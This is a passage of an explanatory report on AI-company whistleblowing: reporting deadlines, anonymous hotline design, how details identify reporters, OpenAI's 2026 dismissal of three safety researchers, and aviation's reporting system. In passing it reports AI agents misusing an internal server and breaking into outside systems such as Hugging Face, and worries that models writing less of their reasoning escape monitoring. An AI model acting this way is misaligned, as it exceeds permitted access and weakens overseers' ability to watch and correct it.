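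The German wiki case falls outside both sets of rules because, according to The Next Web, the agents' posts caused neither a security incident nor measurable harm. Discovering a jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI is also not in itself a reportable incident, nor is an employee's warning about poor monitoring. The deadlines therefore do little for reports made early enough for a company to prevent harm.

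A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is fair to companies that learn of a problem late, but it also gives more time to a company that is slow to recognise a problem its staff have already seen. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal server. A regulator would struggle to argue that the company was aware of a reportable breach at that point, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face and the staff didn't think the test needed to stop.

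Even a report filed on time may not help the victim. If the EU's five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, but to European officials rather than Australian ones. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to warn the organisation whose systems its agents entered, although other laws may, particularly when the breach exposes personal data.

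Authorities can investigate without waiting for a company's report. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over it in August, and 15 states demanded that the company preserve evidence. California's portal gives outsiders a way to alert officials earlier, but the form is for critical safety incidents, so a moderator deleting thousands of strange posts from an old wiki would have had no such incident to report.

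## Can a reporter stay anonymous and still be believed?

Executives who receive a signed warning can ask its author for details and consider whether that person is usually right. With an anonymous report, they have to decide whether to believe it without knowing who wrote it. Details that would convince them, such as a date or a document, often reveal the author's identity.

### How an anonymous mailbox works

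The web mailboxes that many hotlines now include usually work as follows.

1. The reporter opens a web form and writes the report without logging in to a company account.
2. The software encrypts the report and gives the reporter a case number and password, or similar credentials.
3. The reporter keeps the credentials. If the system holds no email address, it can't tell the reporter that a message has arrived.
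4. An investigator reads the report and leaves questions in the mailbox.
5. The reporter logs in again to answer them.

OpenAI's Integrity Line runs on software of the same name from EQS Group, a compliance software company. According to EQS Group's *Integrity Line*, the company's servers store no IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), locations or device details. Each customer holds its own decryption key, so EQS Group can't read the reports.

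Other providers let reporters trade some anonymity for convenience. IntegrityCounts' *How can I protect my identity while filing a report online?* describes an option in which the provider knows the reporter's identity but the employer doesn't. The provider can then email alerts to the reporter, but a hacker or a court order might expose the reporter's name.

Attachments can identify a reporter. A document may contain its author's name, and a photograph may record where it was taken. Some portals remove this metadata automatically, as Ethicontrol promises in *Internal reporting channels*. EQS Group helps case handlers anonymise attachments, but a handler may have opened the file by then, so it is safer to clean files before uploading them.

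Even a well-designed mailbox leaves some information visible:

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Mailbox host | The reporter's IP address during the connection, even if the host doesn't store it |
| Employer, as recipient | The text, attachments and time of each message |
| Employer, as owner of the device or network | The visit to the mailbox, and files the person opened, printed or copied |
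| Internet provider | The name of the site, or only the use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from |

### What OpenAI's promise about metadata covers

OpenAI promises that it has no way to access identifying metadata. This is plausible for the mailbox itself, because OpenAI can't get connection records from EQS Group if EQS Group doesn't keep them.

The promise does not cover OpenAI's own records. AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* warns that employers may have file access logs, printer histories and records of USB connections. Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers raise concerns, warns visitors to its online safe that if they are using a work device or network, their employer may already have logged the visit. A personal phone with a workplace app can also be risky.

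OpenAI's policy links to a short address, "go/integrity". Such addresses usually work only on a company's own network or devices, and the server that redirects them can record who used them. An employee who follows the link from a work laptop could therefore leave a record of their visit before reaching the anonymous form.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's investigators may search such records to identify a reporter. OpenAI could promise not to, but it would still need the logs to investigate leaks and intrusions. A security team looking into a leaked document might identify the author of a hotline report by accident.

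The policy's rules also vary by country. In the EU, the requirement for a reporter's consent extends to details that could indirectly identify them. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of people who report workplace or sexual harassment.

### From 3,000 employees to six

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees. One of them reports that managers at a launch meeting on 3 March decided to skip a required biological-weapons test, and attaches the test plan. Only 40 employees can open that plan, and six of those 40 attended the meeting.

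| What the report contains | Possible authors | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "A required safety test was skipped" | 3,000 | Ask which test; perhaps close the case as too vague |
| The test plan | 40 | Compare the plan with the test results |
| The test plan and the meeting | 6 | Find out who made the decision, and why |

The plan makes the group of possible authors 75 times smaller, and the meeting reduces it from 40 to six. If the access log shows that only two of the six opened the plan that week, the company has two suspects. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the recipient has to read the facts to investigate them.

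None of this proves who wrote the report, since an attendee may have told a colleague about the meeting. But a manager looking for someone to blame may not wait for proof, and could suspect the one person who objected at the meeting even if someone else sent the report.

Leaving out the meeting where a decision was made protects the reporter but removes the best evidence of who made it. Follow-up questions create the same problem. An investigator who asks "Were you in the room?" may only want to know how reliable the account is, but the answer could narrow the possible reporters from 40 to six.

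Sometimes a reporter can point to evidence instead of supplying it. In this example, the reporter could ask Compliance to compare the plan with the results for the final model, without mentioning the meeting. An investigator who found the test missing could then learn about the meeting independently. This approach works for a decision that left records, but not for a threat that one of the six heard a manager make.

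### How often investigators confirm anonymous reports

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous. Investigators fully or partly confirmed 34 per cent of anonymous reports, compared with 50 per cent of named ones. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, found that 56 per cent of reports were anonymous.

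The actual gap in confirmation rates may be larger, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports are probably closed for that reason more often than named ones.

But part of the gap may come from what people report anonymously. These figures combine reports from all the organisations:

| Subject | Anonymous | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
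| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Bribery and corruption | 41% | 40% |

People are more likely to report anonymously when the subject is discrimination or bribery, which may be hard to prove whoever reports them. A fairer test would compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject. The figures for different channels also suggest that anonymity isn't the only reason some reports are confirmed less often. At the median organisation, 71 per cent of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of telephone reports, yet investigators confirmed 39 per cent of web reports and only 33 per cent of telephone reports.

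Anonymous reports are confirmed less often than named ones, but a company that ignored them would still miss many valid reports. Suppose a company finishes investigating 100 reports, 55 of them anonymous, and confirms each kind at NAVEX's median rate. It would confirm about 19 anonymous reports and 22 or 23 named ones, so almost half of the confirmed reports would be anonymous.

NAVEX's data come mostly from ordinary workplace complaints, so they are only a rough guide to reports about AI safety. A skipped test may be easier to confirm than discrimination because the company should have records of the tests it ran. A complaint that a lawful launch is reckless may be harder to confirm because it depends on judgement, and the investigator may want to know how much the reporter understands.

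### The case against anonymity

Investigators often can't get answers from anonymous reporters. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. Some of those who didn't return may have had no questions to answer, and NAVEX found that anonymous cases took only a few days longer to close than named ones. Investigators can reduce the problem by asking their most important questions early.

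Another objection is that anonymity lets people make malicious claims without facing consequences. The threat of losing protection for a knowingly false report does little to deter someone if OpenAI doesn't know who they are. But the low confirmation rate doesn't show that malice is common, because an honest person can misunderstand what happened. Investigators should look for independent evidence before they discipline anyone, whether or not the accuser gives a name.

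An attacker can also use an anonymous form to target the company that receives the reports. In its advice on suspicious reports, NAVEX says its system scans attachments but warns that opening a link can still be risky. At an AI company, a spy could pose as a whistleblower to get an investigator to open a malicious page. NAVEX recommends replying through the secure system and keeping the channel open.

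The legal objection is harder to answer, because an employee who sues for retaliation usually has to connect the punishment to the report, and a manager can reply that nobody knew who sent it. But an employer might punish someone it only suspects. The mailbox credentials could help that person prove they wrote the report, but not that the manager suspected them. A dated copy held by a lawyer, and any messages in which managers speculated about who wrote it, would help more.

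A reporter can start anonymously and give a name later, but can't withdraw the name once it is given. The US National Archives' inspector general, in *Reporting Tips*, warns callers that any name they give goes in the case file. This is a good reason to start anonymously when the legal position is uncertain.

### Psst's safe and the search for a second witness

Psst tries to make anonymous reports more credible by combining them. Employees deposit information in its digital safe and can choose to keep it encrypted unless someone else deposits a related concern, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Psst also offers free legal help. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees in a test version of the safe.

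Gibson told TIME that she wanted to remove herself from the matching process, so that even she would not see a deposit without a match. In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for a safe that could work this way. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes three ways for people to prove that they work for a company without giving their names:

- Visiting Psst's server from the company's network, through a connection that appears to go to an ordinary website. The server recognises the company's IP address and issues a signed token.
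- Using a browser extension to prove that a site such as LinkedIn has verified their work email address, while hiding the address itself.
- Sending a computer-generated shopping list from their work email to their personal one. The company's mail server adds a digital signature, which Psst can check.

Each method has weaknesses. Small companies may not have recognisable IP addresses, and visitors sometimes use a company's network. An employer that knew about the shopping-list method could search its outgoing mail for similar lists, even though they look innocent.

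After this check, the reporter's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient can read it. The software splits the encrypted report into fragments, labels them with the company and the type of issue, and stores them on independent servers. When enough reports with the same labels arrive, the servers release their fragments, and the recipient can reassemble and read the reports. No single server can open a report early.

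The choice of labels affects which reports match. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as one possible label. At a company with many safety disputes, that label could match a complaint about a skipped test with one about an unrelated chatbot. Narrower labels would avoid this, but two people might then describe the same problem differently, and their reports would never match.

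Matching also works poorly for secrets that few people know. Suppose one of the six people at the invented meeting deposits a report, and each of the other five has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of a second report is only 41 per cent. If all 40 people with access to the plan understood the problem, the chance would be 98 per cent. A second witness makes a report harder to dismiss, but someone who knows of an urgent danger shouldn't leave their report sealed until another witness comes forward.

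### Asking an expert without making a report

AIWI's *Third Opinion* service is for people who aren't sure they have anything to report. It lets someone at a frontier AI company ask independent experts a question without naming the company or revealing confidential information.

The person submits a question through Tor, receives login credentials and checks back every day or two. AIWI's staff help refine the question, usually in an anonymous call with the camera off. They then find suitable experts, who must agree to confidentiality before seeing the question. AIWI relays the answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

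The engineer with the skipped test might ask, "When is a dangerous-capability test on an earlier model good enough for a later version?" Staff at any AI company could ask this, so the wording reveals little. AIWI also suggests disguising the writing style by rewriting the question with a language model that runs on one's own computer.

Third Opinion avoids much of the conflict between anonymity and credibility because the experts don't have to believe an accusation. But nobody investigates the company, and a general question may get a general answer. The process can take several weeks, which is too slow for a launch in ten days. The founders acknowledge in *Launching Third Opinion* that a court could force them to hand over conversations they haven't yet deleted, which is another reason not to include secrets in a question.

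### The EU channel and lawyers

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people who do want an investigation. It runs on the same Integrity Line software as OpenAI's hotline, as shown by the web address in guidance from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The main difference is who receives the report. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies but has not verified how they work in practice.

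Officials can keep the report from the employer, but their questions may reveal the source. If they ask the invented company about the meeting on 3 March, its managers will think of the same six people. Officials could instead request the results of all required tests, preferably from several companies, though that would take longer.

The tool is only for people with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer, so the German wiki moderator would probably not qualify. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to the public, but it requires a name and contact details and excludes complaints about the Act's main duties for general-purpose models.

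A lawyer can make an anonymous report more credible by checking the client's employment and documents, then approaching a regulator without naming the client. The lawyer can also answer follow-up questions after consulting the client. Legal privilege generally protects their conversations more strongly than a nonprofit's promise of confidentiality would. AIWI can put people in touch with free lawyers, even anonymously. The lawyer and client must still decide whether to mention the meeting, because that detail narrows down who the reporter could be as much in a lawyer's letter as in an anonymous one.

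| Route | Who reads the information | What makes it credible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psst's safe, with the prototype tools | The chosen recipient, after a match | Proof of employment and a second report | May stay sealed |
| Third Opinion | AIWI and selected experts | A general question needs no proof | No investigation |
| EU AI Office | Three officials at first | Officials can ask questions and investigate | Their inquiries may reveal the source |
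| Lawyer | The lawyer, then anyone the client approves | The lawyer has checked the client and documents | The facts may still identify the client |

### Why researchers need names less

A company can often believe an independent researcher who gives no name, because it can test the reported flaw itself. Researchers can also build a record of accurate reports under a pseudonymous bounty account, although most paid programmes now require a passport check that identifies them to the portal.

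A researcher who doesn't need payment has other options. OpenAI lists a direct email address for security reports, with an encryption key, alongside its Bugcrowd page. Encryption hides the message but not the sender's address, so a pseudonymous researcher needs a separate email account. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can relay questions between the researcher and the company, which is useful when a flaw is complicated or the researcher fears a lawsuit. The company then has to trust the coordinator's judgement, but it can still reproduce the flaw.

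A jailbreak report may reveal who found the flaw in a way that an ordinary bug report may not. If the researcher found the jailbreak on a company's hosted model, the company may be able to search its logs for the prompt and find the account that sent it. Leaving out the exact prompt would protect the researcher but make the flaw harder to reproduce. Researchers can avoid this tradeoff only with models they can download and run on their own computers, where the developer never sees the prompts.

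## Are people who report protected from retaliation?

An employee who signs a report, or is identified despite reporting anonymously, depends on the law and the employer's restraint for protection. Most people worry about dismissal, but a company can also make criticism expensive for former staff, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until May 2024.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company, to keep their vested equity, according to the technology news site The Information. Vested equity is a stake in the company that someone has already earned as part of their pay, so people who refused to sign stood to lose past earnings. A former employee could break the agreement without revealing a trade secret, for instance by telling a reporter that managers didn't take safety seriously.

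Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the "Right to Warn" letter, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Few people could easily afford to do the same.

When the terms became public, OpenAI dropped the requirement. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate.

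OpenAI kept its separate confidentiality rules. These are easier to defend, since any company has secrets to protect, but an employer can also use them as a pretext for punishing someone. OpenAI and three former safety researchers disagree about whether the company did this in October 2026.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang co-wrote a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used it to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down.

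The table draws mainly on a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The date of the dismissals comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafts a proposal for companies to avoid models with less readable reasoning |
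| August | Balesni and others at OpenAI write a similar proposal |
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's new Astra model reveals less of its thinking |
| Later in September | OpenAI opens a leak investigation, and its security staff ask the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them in simultaneous meetings |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
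| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |
| 29 October | Twenty members of Congress write to Sam Altman about the case |

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the logs, on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

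Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the August proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He had also discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the messages stayed mixed with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. Korbak and colleagues write that she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

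All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and deny being the source of the Astra story. Greenblatt denies it too.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable.

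The company has not published its evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private. This policy is normal and may also protect the employees, but it means outsiders cannot check either account. The letter mentions rumours inside OpenAI about a board-level memo. The three say nobody put this allegation to them.

Part of the dispute concerns Signal, where security officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also destroy records, and state authorities had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about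 the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore had good reason to forbid disappearing messages about the attack, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether any such instruction reached the three researchers.

The phone checks also matter to staff who had nothing to do with the leak. Someone who has contacted a lawyer or the Attorney General may have those messages on the same phone as chats with colleagues. If a company asks to see one conversation, the employee can refuse and look guilty, or agree and risk exposing a protected report.

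In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar disputes could reflect a habit of punishing critics, or they could arise because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do and so break confidentiality rules more often.

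### What has happened since

In the letter described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

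The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter didn't mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers can embarrass a company with a letter, but they can't use one to force it to reinstate an employee.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The three researchers had feared their dismissal would become an excuse to end such work. It didn't, but they all consider the terms a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-like access, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

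The terms for Apollo show why an employee with a concern might still keep quiet. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. The publishing restriction protects OpenAI from gossip being presented as a finding. The rule about conversations is harder to justify, because OpenAI would learn which employee had come forward.

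California also sued OpenAI that month. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's office runs the hotline that OpenAI's policy recommends to staff. An employee who calls it now is giving information to the company's opponent in court, which may make the call both more useful and more frightening.

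### What OpenAI's policy protects

OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, a pattern of isolating someone, and any action meant to discourage others from speaking up. Honest feedback and performance management don't count. The policy protects people who raise concerns inside the company or report to an outside authority. Its examples of outside authorities are all government bodies, and it does not expressly include an evaluator that OpenAI has hired.

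| What an employee does | How the policy treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns colleagues or executives about less readable models | Protected, if in good faith |
| Reports to Congress, a regulator or the state Attorney General | Protected, if in good faith; no notice to OpenAI needed |
| Gives an evaluator information OpenAI has approved for sharing | Not listed as protected reporting, but presumably ordinary work |
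| Gives an evaluator anything else confidential | Possible misconduct, as unauthorised disclosure to a third party |
| Discusses company business on an unapproved messaging app | Possible misconduct |

A researcher investigating a serious incident would probably do several of these things in a week. The policy forbids OpenAI from punishing someone for raising a protected concern, so the dispute is about motive as well as conduct. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for his internal warnings, as he claims, it broke its policy even if he also broke the rule on messaging apps. But his warnings don't protect him if the company acted only because he mishandled information, as it says.

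A court applying SB 53 would have to decide similar questions about any internal warnings, though the law doesn't protect disclosures to a private evaluator.

OpenAI's definition of its personnel includes "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which might cover a contracted evaluator that raises its own concern. But an employee who takes the same concern to that evaluator has no such wording to rely on.

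*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, warns that staff may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, or because everyone at the company gains from a release or a rise in its value. It suggests that companies state explicitly what employees should share, and hold private interviews that are credibly anonymous.

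Anthropic has tried the first of these. When it gave METR's staff employee-like access in October, it told its own employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures. Anthropic's employees therefore at least know what they can't share. But the exceptions include the subject that most worried Korbak and Balesni, since a model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning people can read.

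The three researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals. Open disagreement was common at OpenAI before the dismissals, when 394 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development. A similar letter next year would be a rough test of whether employees are still as willing to disagree openly.

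### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Evidence from other industries gives some idea of how often reporting goes badly. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and what followed.

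Where a fact was missing, they gave a range. The low end is the result if the answer was no in every unclear case, and the high end is the result if it was yes.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Money as a motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
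| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |

Many people had mixed motives, so the first three rows overlap. A company that dismisses a warning because its author holds a grudge may miss a real danger.

At least four of the 30 received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to someone outside. Beri and Baker see whistleblowing as a long process in which people turn to more independent recipients as earlier reports fail. If AI staff behave similarly, a company that ignores or punishes an internal report makes an external one more likely.

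The study can't establish how often ordinary whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The lists probably contain too many cases of retaliation, because whistleblowers are more likely to become famous if they are fired than if their manager quickly fixes the problem. But every report in the sample eventually succeeded, so the lists leave out people whose employers silenced them before anyone listened, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were in the United States, and the typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, far more than a young AI company.

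Beri and Baker check some of their results against other research, including a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. A law that gives someone their job back two years later does little to relieve such problems.

They also argue that AI whistleblowers should receive a share of any fine, as SEC whistleblowers do, partly to make up for the well-paid careers they risk. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 per cent. It received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. An employee deciding whether to risk a job can't count on a reward, although these figures don't give a success rate because many of the awards were probably for tips from earlier years.

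### Why two SEC figures don't add up to a risk

Advocates often warn staff that reporting internally is dangerous. AIWI cites two SEC figures that seem to show how dangerous it is. People who had reported internally made up 75 per cent of successful cases and 95 per cent of retaliation cases. According to AIWI, the retaliation figure has led the National Whistleblower Center, headed by a whistleblower lawyer, to urge great caution about internal channels. AIWI gives no year for the retaliation figure and no number of cases for either figure.

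If the two figures could be combined, internal reporters would seem to be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as other whistleblowers. They make up 75 per cent of whistleblowers but 95 per cent of the victims, and (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = 6.3.

That calculation is wrong because the percentages describe different groups. The 75 per cent figure covers only people whose information helped the SEC win a case, so it excludes people whose tips did not, and people who told a manager but never contacted the SEC. The 95 per cent figure covers people with a documented complaint of retaliation, whether or not their original report succeeded. Calculating a risk ratio requires the number of people who used each route, which neither figure includes.

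In an invented example, 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 100 of them suffer retaliation, and 95 of those 100 had reported internally first. Whether reporting internally first was riskier than other routes depends on how many of the 1,000 people took each route.

| Reported internally first | Went straight outside | Retaliation after internal report | Retaliation after going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
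| 750 | 250 | 12.7% | 2% |
| 900 | 100 | 10.6% | 5% |
| 950 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 990 | 10 | 9.6% | 50% |

The same 95 per cent is consistent with internal reporting being six times as dangerous, equally dangerous, or much safer. The share of whistleblowers who report internally first can vary widely, and it was only half in Beri and Baker's sample.

Internal reporting may carry more risk because the employer knows about it, but the SEC figures can't measure that risk. They do show that people who follow their company's preferred route make up nearly all the documented retaliation cases, so these people need protection at least as much as those who go to a regulator. Companies could compare the risks for their own staff by counting reports on each route and checking a year later what had happened to the people who made them.

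### What AI company staff think of their channels

A ban on retaliation encourages reporting only if people know about the ban and trust it. *Call on AI Companies*, a post for the campaign to publish whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff at frontier AI companies. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". An employee who asks how to report a concern may seem to have one, which is a practical reason to publish the policy where anyone can read it.

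The post doesn't say how many people AIWI interviewed or how it chose them. People who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to a whistleblower support group, so "many" can't be turned into a percentage.

AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open to any employee at the frontier companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and covers how staff raise concerns and how companies manage risk. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not rank companies. That should make employees more willing to answer honestly, since their answers can't help or hurt their employer. But job applicants won't be able to use the survey to find out which companies' staff trust their hotline. Participation is voluntary, so worried employees may again be over-represented.

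Companies fill in the Future of Life Institute's surveys themselves. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes questions about whom a policy protects and who may receive reports, such as a board member, an ombudsperson or an outside authority. A company can answer these accurately even if most of its staff have never heard of the policy, so the surveys are no substitute for asking staff.

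When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which didn't name the company.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation offers a different kind of protection. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, which supports Senator Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, uses the industry as its case study. One of the best-known parts of aviation's approach is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

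Pilots had good reason to hide their mistakes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA has no such power, so it receives the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send one. The reporter gives a name and contact details, and NASA's analysts can call to ask questions. They then make the report anonymous by removing the identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as a receipt. NASA publishes reports in a searchable database and warns the FAA and others about hazards.

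The FAA promises in return to limit penalties. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it

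The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence against a pilot, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports about accidents or crimes on to the authorities with the names attached. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

NASA's system protects people from the regulator. Airline employees who report safety violations rely on a separate federal law for protection against dismissal. AI company staff mainly fear their employer, and an engineer at OpenAI has no licence that California could suspend. The equivalent of the FAA's promise would have to come from the company, or from a law that stops it from dismissing someone for an honest mistake they reported.

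Some features could still carry over to AI. A body with no power to punish and no stake in product launch dates could receive reports from several AI companies and look for patterns. Its staff could question the person reporting before deleting their name, which would avoid much of the difficulty investigators have with anonymous mailboxes. A dated receipt would help that person prove later that they had reported before the company took action against them.

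Removing names would protect fewer people in AI than in aviation, though. A pilot who describes a confused approach to a busy airport is one of thousands who fly there. Only six people attended the invented launch meeting where managers skipped a biological-weapons test, and their employer would recognise the meeting from a published summary. The limit on penalties wouldn't help those managers either, because they skipped the test on purpose. That exclusion is sensible, but it makes the system better suited to accidents, such as an engineer leaving a monitoring tool off overnight, than to deliberate risk-taking.

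In its October statement, OpenAI made a looser promise than the FAA's, saying it would "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". A pilot can check four published conditions before deciding whether to report a mistake, whereas OpenAI decides afterwards what counts as good faith. Wang says that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes, which is the kind of prompt admission that NASA's system was built to encourage. OpenAI gives a different reason for dismissing her, and the two sides have not agreed on an independent body to decide between their accounts.
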